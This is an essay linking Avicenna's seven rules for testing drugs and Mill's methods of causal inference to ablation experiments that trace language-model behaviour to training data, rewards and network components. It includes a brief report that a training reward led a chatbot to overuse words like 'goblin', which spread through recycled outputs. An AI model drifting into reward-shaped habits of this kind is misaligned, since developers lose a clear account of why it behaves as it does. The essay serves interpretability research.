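# Avicenna's and Mill's methods of causal inference as a template for tracing AI model behaviour to parts of training through ablation

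## What it means to attribute a behaviour to a part of training

Attributing an AI model's behaviour to a part of its training means finding out which part is responsible for it. The main tool is ablation, a medical word for removal, in which researchers take one part away and see whether the behaviour disappears. Similar reasoning appears in the work of the Persian physician and philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina, about 980 to 1037), who wrote rules for telling a drug's effects from changes that merely happen at the same time. In 1843 the English philosopher John Stuart Mill published methods for identifying the cause among several possible causes that occur together.

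People usually need to attribute an AI model's behaviour to a part of its training because something has gone wrong. Late in 2025, ChatGPT began to talk about goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and a few versions later the habit was hard to miss. The company had to decide what to remove from training. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblins, nearly eighty times as many per response as everywhere else. OpenAI had used a score in training to encourage that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the score was higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers to the same problem without them. Yet mentions of goblins had also risen, in nearly the same proportion, in answers where the Nerdy personality was switched off and the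 score had never applied. OpenAI's explanation is that the habit spread, partly through the reuse of the model's own answers as training text.

OpenAI retired the personality, dropped the score and filtered creature words out of the training data. Making all three changes is a sensible way to get rid of goblins, but it makes their source hard to identify. If a later model is free of them, the cause may have been the score, the recycled text, or the two together.

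### How a language model is made

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of parameters, values that start out random and that training adjusts. During pretraining, a program runs the model over a huge body of text and at each position computes a loss, −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A *q* of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a *q* of 0.01 a loss of about 4.6. The program nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

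The resulting model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers use post-training to make it a better one. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they apply the same next-token rule to example conversations that show the answers they want. In preference training, they supply pairs of answers, one better than the other, and shift the model towards the better one; direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common technique. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a grade, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's score that favoured goblins was one such reward.

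Commercial laboratories publish only an outline of how they train their models. Anthropic, for instance, describes its Claude Sonnet 5.5 as pretrained on "large, diverse datasets" and then put through "substantial post-training". The Allen Institute for AI has released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, so outsiders can see the whole sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics and code, and a shorter stage on long documents, followed by SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. A training component is anything in such a sequence that the makers could leave out or change, whether a dataset, a reward signal or an entire stage.

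The finished network has parts of a different sort. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the standard description. The network is a stack of layers, and a list of numbers for each token, its current state, passes up through them. Every layer contains several attention heads, which fetch information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. The block consists of neurons; each responds to some pattern in the state and writes something back in return. Heads and blocks add their outputs to what is already there:

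new state = old state + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

Layers, heads and neurons are model components. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can delete one head's contribution and leave the rest of the network running, although later layers then receive a changed input.

### What made the behaviour and what carries it

The two lists of parts lead to two experiments. In a retraining ablation, researchers train the model again without one training component and compare its behaviour with that of the full version, to find out what produced the behaviour. In a network ablation, they switch off a model component in the finished network to find out what carries the behaviour now. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of such techniques, lists the usual ways to switch off a component as setting its output to zero or replacing it with its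 average over many inputs. Setting the output to zero is simple but can put the network into states that never occur in normal use, so some of the resulting damage may be an artefact of the method.

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) observe that separate research communities developed around training data and model components, and that they use different terms for similar techniques. The researchers regard findings about data and findings about components as complementary. The case of copying shows that the two kinds of finding are not interchangeable.

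Induction heads are attention heads that help a language model continue patterns that have already occurred in a text. If "A B" has appeared and "A" turns up again, they raise the probability of "B". In earlier network ablation experiments, Crosbie and Shutova found that switching these heads off impairs a model's ability to learn from a few examples in its prompt. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated which training texts did most to form the heads in four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters. The top-ranked texts were full of repetition and included XML, LaTeX (the code behind typeset mathematics), database rows and strings of gibberish.

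They then retrained the models through the period in which the heads emerge, with the same random seeds and data order, but cancelled the effect of the most influential texts, at most a tenth of the total. The heads formed later or more weakly, whereas cancelling the same number of random texts made almost no difference. But the heads in the deprived models eventually reached about the same strength as in the others, and they kept developing even when the experimenters cancelled 95% of the texts in the period. Chen and colleagues call the repetitive text necessary, but these results show that it is necessary only for the speed at which the heads form. An engineer could therefore cripple copying by switching off the heads, but would only delay it by deleting the XML.

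The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose OpenAI had found the neurons that favour the word "goblin" and silenced them. That might have stopped one model from favouring the word, but the next model trained with the same reward would have learned to favour it again.

### The missing comparison

Behind every ablation stands a counterfactual: what would have happened if one thing had been different and everything else the same. For a training component, the counterfactual is the same model made without it, and the effect of the component is a subtraction:

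effect = behaviour with the component − behaviour without it

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) defines memorisation in this form, as a model's ability to predict a text after training on it minus the ability it would have had without that training. Only one of the two terms exists for any given model. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, following Paul Holland (1986).

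Model makers can repeat a training run from the same random numbers with one dataset missing, whereas doctors cannot observe how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it. Expense usually stops model makers from doing this. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, put the training of the shared 32-billion-parameter base of the larger Olmo 3 models at about 1.12 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). At the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, repeating that work without one dataset would cost about $2.2 million. The post-training specific to the plain conversational version took 7,128 GPU-hours, or about $14,000. Late components are therefore much cheaper to test than early ones, and testing every document in a pretraining corpus one by one would require a separate run for each document.

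Developers run many experiments. Morrison and colleagues found that 82% of the computing behind Olmo 3 went into development, which includes ablations, failed runs and searches for good settings. But the Olmo 3 team made its pretraining choices using small models, which often score no better than chance on hard tasks and differ by amounts that are hard to distinguish from noise. Relying on these results also requires assuming that a dataset's effect on a small model carries over to the full model.

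A substitute that takes less compute is to compare versions of one model saved after successive training stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this method to track changes in Olmo models and the Swiss-developed Apertus. The comparison shows at which stage a change appeared, but not whether that stage would have had the same effect on a model with different earlier training. The Olmo 3 release allows a direct check in one case, because it includes RL-Zero, a variant trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT.

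Even a complete retraining may not supply the missing term, because two runs of the same recipe can produce models that behave differently. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities. The models differed only in the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them, and tested it on examples that mixed the two groups. The pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

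Differences like these, which come from the seed alone, are called seed variance. For two of the 278 models picked at random, there is about a one in twelve chance that one scores at least 0.30 and the other falls in the lowest group, below 0.205. A researcher who had removed a harmless dataset from the second model's training might wrongly attribute the difference to the removal. Large models trained on ordinary text may vary less, and runs that differ only in seed typically reach similar scores on standard tests. But researchers cannot know whether a particular behaviour is that stable without training more than one model with the dataset and more than one without it. Even then, the average over several runs describes the training recipe and does not fully answer the question about the one model that is misbehaving, a limitation that Lesci and colleagues point out in earlier work on memorisation.

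The other danger is a confounder, a factor that changes along with the suspected cause and also affects the outcome. Removing a dataset also leaves the model with less text overall, and a model may lose an ability for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues controlled for this by deleting the same quantity of other text at random. A less obvious confounder can arise in reinforcement learning. Suppose two laboratories apply different rewards to different base models, and one model gains far more on a mathematics test. The reward may be the cause, or that model's midtraining data may have contained the test questions. Ettinger and colleagues note from earlier studies that spurious rewards can work as well as true ones when the data is contaminated in this way. For RL-Zero, they removed the overlap between the reinforcement-learning data and the earlier training text.

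Comparisons between finished models from different makers are almost always confounded, because the models differ in both pretraining and fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of human-like biases in language models, avoids this by fine-tuning each of two pretrained models on both models' instruction data, three times with different seeds. The study could then check whether the resulting patterns of 32 biases grouped by pretraining or by instruction data.

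### An analogy with older methods

Three of Mill's methods are relevant to attributing a behaviour to a part of training. In the method of agreement, we infer that the one circumstance shared by all cases of an effect is its cause. In the method of difference, we compare a case that shows the effect with one that does not, and if they differ in only one circumstance, we infer that this circumstance is the cause. In the method of concomitant variation, we infer a causal connection when an effect changes in step with a circumstance. OpenAI's search for the source of its models' goblin mentions began with something close to agreement, when it found that creature words clustered under one personality. It then used concomitant variation by tracking how mentions rose over the course of training. The method of difference would require two models that differ only in the suspect reward, and OpenAI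 reports no such pair.

Using these methods as a template for AI research is an analogy, and it may fail in places. No published source appears to derive ablation, or the template, from Avicenna. The nearest parallel is in the philosophy of science, where Pietsch, in *Nothing New Under the Sun*, argues that language models themselves learn by a version of the method of difference, with the preceding tokens as the circumstances and the next token as the effect. His argument does not involve ablation, but his illustration fits it well. To find out which switch works which ceiling light in an unfamiliar room, one flips a single switch and leaves the others as they are, because moving another switch at the same time would make the inference unreliable.

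Pietsch traces this family of methods back "at least" to Roger Bacon, Duns Scotus and William of Ockham. There is a case for starting earlier, with Avicenna, who lived at least two centuries before them and whom Pietsch does not include. In the part of his encyclopaedia *The Healing* that deals with demonstration, Avicenna contrasted Aristotle's induction with a method he called *tajriba*, which the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science translates as "tried and tested experience". Both begin from observation, but Avicenna held that induction could not provide the certain and universal premises it was supposed to, and that *tajriba* could, within limits, give natural science principles to work from.

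## Avicenna's rules for testing drugs, about 1012 to 1037

Avicenna wrote about *tajriba* both as a physician and as a philosopher. The second book of his *Canon of Medicine*, an encyclopaedia he wrote from about 1012 to 1025, contains seven rules for finding out by experience what a drug does. In *On Demonstration*, the part of *The Healing* that deals with proof, he asked what justifies drawing a general conclusion from such experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ibn Sina's Logic* (2018) dates *The Healing* to the 1020s, so the two works overlap in time.

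*Ibn Sina's Canon of Medicine* (Nasser, Tibi and Savage-Smith, 2007), a commentary for the James Lind Library, translates most of the rules. *Avicenna and Galen, Philosophy and Medicine* (Karimullah, 2017) gives them in full. The two translations differ on the fourth rule, and the difference affects how closely Avicenna came to one of Mill's methods.

### The seven rules

Avicenna worked in the tradition of the Greek physician Galen, who died around 216. Physicians in this tradition explained health as a balance of four humours (blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile), and they classed every drug as hot or cold and as dry or moist. A drug was "hot" if it warmed the body, whatever its own temperature. They treated an illness with drugs of the opposite quality, so they tended to infer that a drug was cold if it relieved a hot illness such as a fever. Avicenna's rules are mostly checks on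 such inferences. They depend on a distinction between a drug's essential effects, which come from its own nature, and its accidental effects, which come from something else or only through it.

The first rule is that the drug must be free of any acquired quality. Water is cold by nature, but heated water warms people while it stays hot. Almonds are nearly neutral until they go rancid, when they heat strongly. Salted fish also heats strongly, although fish is a cold food. A physician who tested salted fish and concluded that fish is hot would be attributing the salt's effect to the fish.

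The second rule is that the illness must be simple rather than composite. Suppose a patient has a phlegmatic fever, and it goes down after a dose of agaric, a tree fungus. Agaric then looks like a cold drug. But the fever may have gone down only because agaric dissolved the phlegm or drove it out of the body. In that case agaric's essential effect was on the phlegm, and its effect on the fever was accidental. The James Lind Library commentary takes this as a rule against testing drugs on patients with several diseases. But Hostiuc, Negoi and colleagues (2015) write in *Avicenna's Canon of Medicine. Research Methodology and Ethics* that Avicenna considered a composite disease to be a single disease made up of several disorders. That fits the agaric example better, since the phlegm and the fever belong to one illness.

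Under the third rule, the physician tries the drug on two opposite illnesses. Scammony, a strongly laxative plant, will warm and help a patient with a cold illness. It may also help in a hot illness such as tertian fever, which returns every other day, because it expels yellow bile. A physician who tried it only on the fever might conclude that scammony is cold. One who tried it on both illnesses would see it help in both and know that at least one of the benefits might be accidental. The physician would still have to find out which benefit was accidental to decide whether scammony is hot or cold.

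The fourth rule is that the power of the drug should match the power of the illness. A mildly hot drug may do nothing against a very cold illness but produce some warmth in a milder case, so one failure does not prove that a drug has no effect. Avicenna advises beginning with "the weakest" and increasing gradually until the drug's strength is beyond doubt. The translators for the James Lind Library added the word "dosage" in square brackets after "the weakest", and the reading that Avicenna raised the dose depends on that addition. Hostiuc and colleagues, who print the same wording, compare the rule to the first phase of a modern drug trial, in which volunteers receive rising doses. In Karimullah's translation, the physician instead begins with the weakest form of the illness and moves on to stronger ones. This version suits the context better, because Avicenna has just described the same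 drug acting on a less cold illness. In both versions, the physician changes the strength of the drug relative to the illness step by step.

The fifth rule concerns timing. If an effect appears directly after the patient takes the drug, it is probably essential. If nothing happens at first, or if the first effect is the opposite of the later one, Avicenna suspects that the later effect is accidental. He is most suspicious when it appears only after the drug has left the affected part of the body. He gives hot water as an exception, because it heats the body first and cools it afterwards, even though the cooling comes from the nature of water. This exception arises only because the water was heated from outside, which violates the first rule. Karimullah nevertheless concludes that Avicenna regarded timing as a rule of thumb and doubted that even careful observation could always separate essential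 effects from accidental ones.

The sixth rule is that the effect must occur always or in most cases, because what comes from a thing's nature happens regularly. The seventh is that the drug must be tested on the human body. Heat and cold are relative, so a drug that is hotter than a human but colder than a lion or a horse will warm the human and cool the animals. Avicenna thought that rhubarb, for example, was hot for people and very cold for horses. A drug may also have a special property in only one species, such as monk's-hood, which poisons people but does not harm starlings.

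Avicenna intended to include his clinical notes in the *Canon* but lost them. The chapter on testing drugs gives examples but no records of trials, so it is hard to know how far he followed his own rules.

### Why induction was not enough

The sixth rule rests on the general claim that what happens always or mostly does not happen by chance. Avicenna defended this claim in *On Demonstration*, while discussing how a science gets its first principles. In Aristotle's model, a science proves its conclusions from first principles that it does not prove, and induction was supposed to supply these principles. Avicenna took an example of induction from Aristotle: humans, horses and oxen have little bile; these are the long-lived animals; therefore all long-lived animals have little bile.

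One weakness of such reasoning is that the next case may refute its conclusion. Most animals chew by moving the lower jaw, and someone might conclude that all do, but ancient authors believed that the crocodile moves its upper jaw. Avicenna repeats this old objection in other works. In *On Demonstration*, he makes a stronger one that applies even if the observer has checked every case (McGinnis 2003, *Scientific Methodologies in Medieval Islam*).

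Through the senses, an observer can learn that each long-lived animal has little bile, but not that it must. Whether the intellect can add this necessity depends on the sort of feature observed. Some features are part of what it is to be a thing of that kind, as being rational is part of being human. An observer cannot learn these by induction, because deciding which individuals to count as human already requires knowing what a human is. Other features, such as a particular colour, are ones the kind could lack, so no necessary principle can come from them. A third sort follows necessarily from the kind's nature, as the ability to laugh was supposed to follow from being human. But then the nature explains the feature, so the general statement depends on a prior reason and is not a first principle.

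McGinnis calls Avicenna's critique of induction perhaps the most rigorous before the modern period. He thinks it is effective against induction as a way of justifying general statements, but less so against induction as a description of how people arrive at them. Karimullah thinks Avicenna was defending Aristotle, not attacking him, and used Galen's ideas about testing drugs to answer an obvious objection to Aristotle's account. On either reading, Avicenna thought that a list of cases was not enough to justify a general statement.

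### What *tajriba* adds

The chief example in *On Demonstration* is again scammony. People who take it repeatedly purge yellow bile. Chance does not produce the same result always or for the most part, so this is not chance. Nor does scammony purge bile merely because it is a physical body, or all bodies would do so, and a plant cannot purge bile by choice. Something about scammony in particular must be responsible, and Avicenna calls it the power to purge. A short deduction completes the reasoning:

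1. Whatever has the power to purge causes purging.
2. Scammony has the power to purge.
3. Therefore scammony causes purging.

The "power" is a placeholder for whatever in the drug produces the effect. Ancient physicians disagreed about whether drugs worked through a mixture of qualities, through the arrangement of their atoms or by blocking and clearing pores, and McGinnis argues that *tajriba* could not determine which explanation was right. It could establish that something in scammony purges bile, but not what. A retraining ablation has the same limit. If a behaviour disappears when researchers leave out a dataset, they know that the dataset contributed to it, but not which feature of the dataset did so.

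McGinnis thinks that Avicenna's argument relied less on the number of confirming cases than on the absence of contrary ones. The phrase "for the most part" allows a few exceptions, but an exception is first a reason to look for a hidden factor. McGinnis compares this to the discovery of Neptune. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's mechanics predicted, Adams and Leverrier kept the mechanics and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and Galle found it.

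The premise about chance is weaker than it looks, because regularity is good evidence only if the effect is uncommon without the drug. Suppose that half of all patients with some fever would improve within a day without treatment. If ten patients take a useless drug, the probability that all ten improve is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand, so a physician who saw this would be right to rule out luck. But if 95% would improve anyway, the probability is 0.95^10, or about 60%, and a useless drug will usually seem to work every time. Scammony is a favourable example because people rarely have a violent purge for no reason, whereas fevers often go down by themselves.

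Avicenna raised a different difficulty, about an observer who has only ever met black people. Like the physician who has studied scammony, this observer has seen many cases and no exceptions, and by the same reasoning should conclude that all people are black. If *tajriba* leads to that conclusion, it is unreliable, and if it does not, Avicenna has to explain why it works for scammony.

Avicenna's first answer is that repetition gives knowledge only when a deduction accompanies it. McGinnis finds this inadequate, because the observer could construct a matching deduction from a supposed human "power to produce black progeny". Avicenna's second, longer answer is that *tajriba* gives only conditional knowledge, limited to the domain in which the observer made the observations. The observer may conclude that the children of black people, or of the people of that country, are black, but nothing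 about human beings as such. Avicenna accepted the same limit for scammony, allowing that it might not purge bile in some other country. He claimed only that the scammony "in our lands" does so, provided that the drug is sound, the patient is fit for purging and nothing interferes.

Even with this restriction, an observer can mistake an accidental feature for an essential one, and Avicenna lists three ways to do so. The first is to credit a species with something that belongs to its whole genus. In McGinnis's illustration, someone who observes only human beings might think that they die because they are rational, rather than because they are animals. The second is to credit an effect to the wrong one of two properties that always occur together. Every animal with a heart also has kidneys, so an observer might think that kidneys make animals warm-blooded, whereas ancient anatomists gave that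 role to the heart. The third is to extend to a whole kind a trait peculiar to the sample, which is the mistake about skin colour. More observations of the same sort would not correct any of these mistakes. The observer has to look at animals that are not rational, or at people from elsewhere, and where two properties always occur together in nature, observation alone may not be enough.

### Did Avicenna describe Mill's methods first?

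Avicenna's seven rules only partly support the claim in some popular accounts that he was the first to describe the methods of agreement, difference and concomitant variation. Those accounts cite Lenn Goodman's *Islamic Humanism* (2003) in support.

The rule that an effect must occur always or mostly is similar to the method of agreement, since both rely on a circumstance and an effect repeatedly occurring together. Under the method of agreement, a physician would start with patients who had purged bile and look for the one thing they had in common, whereas Avicenna starts with a suspected drug and checks whether the effect follows. His rule also does not require the patients to differ in other respects, although his warning about properties that always occur together shows that he understood why such differences matter.

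Avicenna's rule about strength, in which the physician changes the drug or the illness by degrees, comes closest to Mill's method of concomitant variation. But Avicenna used it to measure a drug's power and to avoid overlooking weak drugs. He does not treat the effect's rising and falling with the drug as proof that the drug is the cause.

The method of difference is the hardest to find in these rules. It would require comparing a patient who takes the drug with a similar patient who does not, and none of the seven rules mentions an untreated patient. Hostiuc and colleagues suggest that the opposite illness in the third rule served as a kind of control group. But the patients in both groups take scammony. Comparing them may help show whether the drug is hot or cold, but it cannot show whether the patients would have recovered without it.

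Karimullah's reconstruction of how Galen and later Arabic commentators reasoned comes closer to the method of difference. He imagines a patient taking scammony under three conditions that might confuse the result, such as the season, the patient's age or an impurity in the drug. The physician then repeats the test, eliminating one condition at a time.

| Observation | Scammony | Confusing conditions present | Purging |
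|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | given | all three | yes |
| 2 | given | two | yes |
| 3 | given | one | yes |
| 4 | given | none | yes |
| 5 | not given | none | no |

Observations 1 to 4 show that purging does not depend on any of the three conditions. Observations 4 and 5 differ only in the scammony, so they are a clear example of the method of difference. But Karimullah added the fifth observation himself to make the logic explicit, and the *Canon* has no corresponding rule.

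It is also doubtful that Avicenna was the first, even where he came close to Mill's methods. A commentary on Aristotle attributed to John Philoponus, who died in 570, describes someone who sees hellebore purge bile on many occasions and concludes that all hellebore purges. Much earlier, Galen remarked that when a patient sleeps well, has a massage and an oil rub, empties his bowels, eats a meal and then feels better, it is not easy to say which of these helped. His solution, which he called qualified experience, was to test a pure drug by itself, on a patient of balanced temperament, in moderate surroundings and at a suitable season.

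Avicenna's demand for a pure drug clearly owes much to Galen. But Galen scattered his conditions over many works and, as Hostiuc and colleagues note, never listed them clearly. Avicenna turned them into a set of rules more detailed than anything in Galen's surviving writings.

### Two objections to inferring causes

McGinnis finds an early version of the distinction between induction and *tajriba* in a book on demonstration by Avicenna's predecessor al-Farabi, a philosopher who died around 950. Avicenna may have taken the distinction from this book, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he often adopted al-Farabi's distinctions and rarely acknowledged him.

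Al-Farabi had considered the comparison that is missing from the seven rules. Galen had cut the nerves of living animals to show that the brain, not the heart, is the origin of the nerves and the seat of the soul's ruling part. An animal with intact nerves has voice, sensation and voluntary movement, and it loses these abilities when the nerves are cut. Al-Farabi agreed that an effect is present when its cause is present and disappears when its cause does, but he denied that the reverse follows. Two things may always be present together and absent together without the first causing the second. Karimullah gives the example of daylight, which is present exactly when the sun is up but does not cause the sun to be up.

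Al-Farabi was asking for logical certainty, and Karimullah imagines that Galen would have replied, "So what?" Cutting a nerve answers part of al-Farabi's objection. The experimenter made the cut, so the loss of voice cannot have caused it. Another part is harder to dismiss, because sensation requires a brain, nerves and other working organs, and an animal will lose it if any one of them fails. Cutting the nerves shows that they are necessary, but not that the brain or any other organ is the source of sensation.

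A researcher who switches off an attention head and sees a behaviour disappear faces much the same problem as Galen did. The head may produce the behaviour, or it may only pass on something that another part of the network produces.

The other objection is associated with the theologian al-Ghazali (1058 to 1111), although al-Baqillani had made it in Avicenna's lifetime. They argued that repetition shows only that two events go together. God may be in the habit of causing a purge whenever someone takes scammony, even if the plant has no power of its own. Avicenna's deduction does not answer this objection, because it assumes that a regular effect must come from the nature of something.

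The objection makes little difference to choosing among possible causes, however, because it applies equally to every supposed natural cause, the salt as much as the fish. Someone who accepts it can still use Avicenna's first rule to find out whether warming regularly follows unsalted fish.

### The rules as requirements on an ablation

Avicenna's seven rules include no comparison with an untreated patient. An ablation provides an equivalent comparison, using the model without the component. But the comparison is informative only if the removal changes nothing else and the researchers measure the right thing, and Avicenna's rules address both problems. Each rule becomes a requirement on the AI experiment, and each requirement has to be justified by evidence from models, not by Avicenna's authority.

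The rule about acquired qualities means that researchers should remove only the component. When the component is a dataset, they can control for the loss of text by comparing the result with that of removing random text, as Chen and colleagues did.

That kind of control does not prevent researchers from crediting a species with an effect that belongs to its genus. Suppose a model trained without a collection of Python programs reasons worse than both the full model and one trained without some random text. Perhaps programs in any language would have taught it to reason equally well. Researchers could test this by replacing the Python with the same amount of Java. If every program in the collection came with an explanation in English, they would face Avicenna's problem of properties that always occur together, but unlike him, they could separate the two by training one model on the programs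 alone and another on the explanations alone.

In ablation, the rule about simple illnesses means that researchers must measure one behaviour at a time. A mathematics score, for example, depends on calculating correctly and on writing the answer in a form that the marking program accepts. If the score drops after researchers remove a dataset, the model may calculate as well as before but write its answers in a different form. The dataset would then affect the form of the answers directly and the score only indirectly, just as agaric affects the fever indirectly.

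Researchers should also test an opposed behaviour, as Avicenna tried scammony on opposite illnesses. Suppose that they leave out a set of safety examples and the new model answers more dangerous requests. The examples may have taught the full model to recognise danger, or they may only have taught it to refuse more often. The second explanation is more plausible if the new model also answers more of the harmless requests that the full model refused.

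Under the rule about strength, researchers can remove a quarter of a dataset, then half, then all of it, and see how the behaviour changes. If removing a quarter has no effect, the dataset may still contribute to the behaviour, because the remaining data may be enough to sustain it. Karimullah's translation suggests a second scale, in which researchers keep the removal fixed and vary how strongly the prompts elicit the behaviour, starting with those that barely elicit it. These weak prompts may reveal a small loss that would not show up with prompts that elicit the behaviour almost every time.

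Time of onset also matters. By saving copies of a model during training, researchers can see whether a behaviour appears soon after they add the suspected component or much later. A long delay suggests that something else may have intervened, such as the recycled answers that helped spread OpenAI's goblins. But timing is not decisive here, just as it was not for Avicenna, since a model may need a lot of further training before an early dataset has a visible effect.

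Avicenna's rule that an effect must occur always or mostly requires repeated tests. In ablation, results vary with the random seed, so researchers need several pairs of models, each with one model trained with the component and one trained without it. An effect that appears in only some of the pairs may be real but depend on a further condition. Avicenna would call it accidental, but he also accepted that obstacles can prevent an effect, which is a reason to look for such a condition before dismissing the effect.

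Finally, the test should be on the target model. Laboratories often choose their pretraining data by experimenting on small models, for the same reason that a physician might prefer to try a drug on a horse. Both of Avicenna's reasons for caution apply. First, a text that is too difficult for a small model to learn from may be easy for a large one, just as the same drug may be cold for a lion and hot for a human. Second, removing a dataset could damage an ability that the large model has and the small one lacks. Researchers who can retrain only small models should limit their conclusions to models of that size, as Avicenna limited his to the scammony of his own country.

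## From the medieval rules to Mill's methods, 1200s to 1843

Latin translators gave European scholars Avicenna's rules for testing drugs but not his defence of them. Gerard of Cremona translated the *Canon of Medicine* in the twelfth century, and it became a standard medical textbook. McGinnis reports that only one chapter of *On Demonstration* reached Latin readers, and it was not the chapter on induction and *tajriba*.

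### From Grosseteste to Herschel

Robert Grosseteste, an English scholar and bishop who died in 1253, used scammony, Avicenna's favourite example, in his commentary on Aristotle's theory of proof. Someone who often sees people take scammony and then purge red bile begins to suspect a connection. Grosseteste wrote that to test it, one should give scammony after removing everything else that purges red bile. McGinnis finds structural similarities between this commentary and *On Demonstration*. He guesses that Grosseteste knew some of the content of *On Demonstration*, and adds that the Latin *Canon* would in any case have supplied many of the same points.

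Two Franciscans came closer to Mill. John Duns Scotus, who died in 1308, argued that whatever a cause without free will produces in most cases is its natural effect, a claim very like Avicenna's about chance. He also described a form of the method of agreement, in which one lists the circumstances each time an effect occurs and looks for the one that is always present. He concluded only that this circumstance can produce the effect, because God could always separate the two. William of Ockham, who died in 1347, added the comparison that Avicenna's rules lack. He held that if an effect occurs when something is present and does not occur when it is absent, with everything else the same, that thing is the cause.

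Francis Bacon turned such comparisons into a procedure in his *Novum Organum* of 1620. To find the nature of heat, he made one table of hot things, such as sunlight and flame, a second of similar things without heat, such as moonlight, and a third of things whose heat varies, such as animals that grow hotter with exercise. He then struck out every property that was missing from a hot thing, was present in a cold one, or did not rise and fall with the degree of heat. He concluded that the remaining property, motion, was the nature of heat.

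David Hume stated two of the methods in 1739. He wrote that if different objects produce the same effect, they do so through some quality they share, and if similar objects produce different effects, the reason is some difference between them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls these rules early versions of agreement and difference. The astronomer John Herschel gave a fuller set in 1830, with rules for presence, absence and proportion. Mill reused Herschel's main example, an investigation of why dew forms, and quoted him at length.

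Nothing in Mill's chapters on the methods suggests that he drew on Avicenna. In them he credits Bacon with the principle of elimination, the French philosopher Auguste Comte with a remark about experiments, and Herschel with many of the examples. An indirect line from the *Canon* through Grosseteste and the Franciscans to Bacon is conceivable, but the first step, from the *Canon* to Grosseteste, is McGinnis's guess. The resemblance between the rules and the methods is weak evidence of influence, because people reason in these ways without being taught. Mill himself said that experimenters had used all the methods long before anyone tried to make a theory of them, and he gave "Dogs bark" as a truth known by agreement and "Fire burns" as one known by difference.

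### The five methods

In *A System of Logic*, first published in 1843, Mill speaks of four methods but gives five rules, which he calls canons. He regards the third as an extension of the first.

1. Agreement: if two or more cases of a phenomenon share only one circumstance, that circumstance is the cause or the effect of the phenomenon.
2. Difference: if one case shows the phenomenon and another does not, and they share every circumstance except one that occurs only in the first, that circumstance is the effect, the cause or a necessary part of the cause.
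3. Joint method of agreement and difference: if two or more cases with the phenomenon share only one circumstance, and two or more cases without it share nothing but the absence of that circumstance, the conclusion is the same as for difference.
4. Residues: if one subtracts from a phenomenon the part that earlier inductions have traced to certain antecedents, the rest is the effect of the remaining antecedents.
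5. Concomitant variations: if one phenomenon varies whenever another varies in some particular way, it is a cause or an effect of the other, or "some fact of causation" connects them.

Mill wrote circumstances as capital letters and their effects as small ones. In the method of agreement, *A B C* leads to *a b c*, and *A D E* leads to *a d e*, so *A* produces *a*. His example was soap, which forms when an alkali is mixed with an oil under varied conditions. In the method of difference, *A B C* leads to *a b c*, but *B C* leads only to *b c*. His example was a bird that is taken from its cage and plunged into carbonic acid gas. It suffocates at once, when hardly anything else has had time to change.

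The explanation of the speed of sound is an example of the method of residues. Physicists had calculated the speed from the known properties of air, but the real speed was higher. Laplace traced the difference to the heat that air gives off when a sound wave compresses it. The method of concomitant variation is for causes that no one can remove. For example, we can't remove the moon to see whether the tides stop, but we can observe that the time and place of high water change with its position. Pretraining is similar. A network without any pretraining has no fluent language in which to show a verbal habit, but researchers can still vary the amount of pretraining.

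Mill wrote that only the method of difference can lead from direct experience to causes with certainty. The method of agreement can pick out a circumstance that always comes before the effect without causing it, as night always comes before day. He therefore recommended agreement mainly for suggesting which circumstance to test by difference, or for subjects in which experiment is impossible.

### What the methods assume

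All these methods work by elimination, and elimination proves something only if the right answer was among the candidates to begin with. Two premises would make the reasoning valid:

- The list is complete, meaning that it includes the true cause.
- The effect has one deterministic cause, a single circumstance that always produces the effect and without which the effect never occurs.

Given these premises, the method of agreement becomes a deduction. The effect never occurs without its cause, so each case with the effect rules out every circumstance absent from that case. If only one circumstance remains, it must be the cause. The method of difference also uses a case without the effect. If the cause had been present in that case, the effect would have occurred, so the case rules out every circumstance present in it.

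For concomitant variation, the second premise has to be that the size of the effect depends on the amount of one circumstance, and that the same amount always produces an effect of the same size. Any circumstance that stayed constant while the effect changed can then be ruled out.

Unlike the method of agreement, the method of difference can work with weaker assumptions. If outcomes are deterministic, two cases that are alike in every respect must have the same outcome, so a difference in outcome must come from some difference between the cases. If they differ only in *A*, then *A* mattered in this instance, even if *B* was also needed or something else could have produced the same effect. The list then has to cover only the respects in which the two cases differ, not every possible cause of the effect.

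Mill acknowledged these assumptions, at least in part. He defended determinism in an earlier chapter as the law of universal causation, and admitted in a later one that he had supposed a single cause for each effect only "for the sake of simplification". The hardest assumption to satisfy is a complete list of antecedents, and he conceded that people can hardly ever compile one for something they cannot produce themselves.

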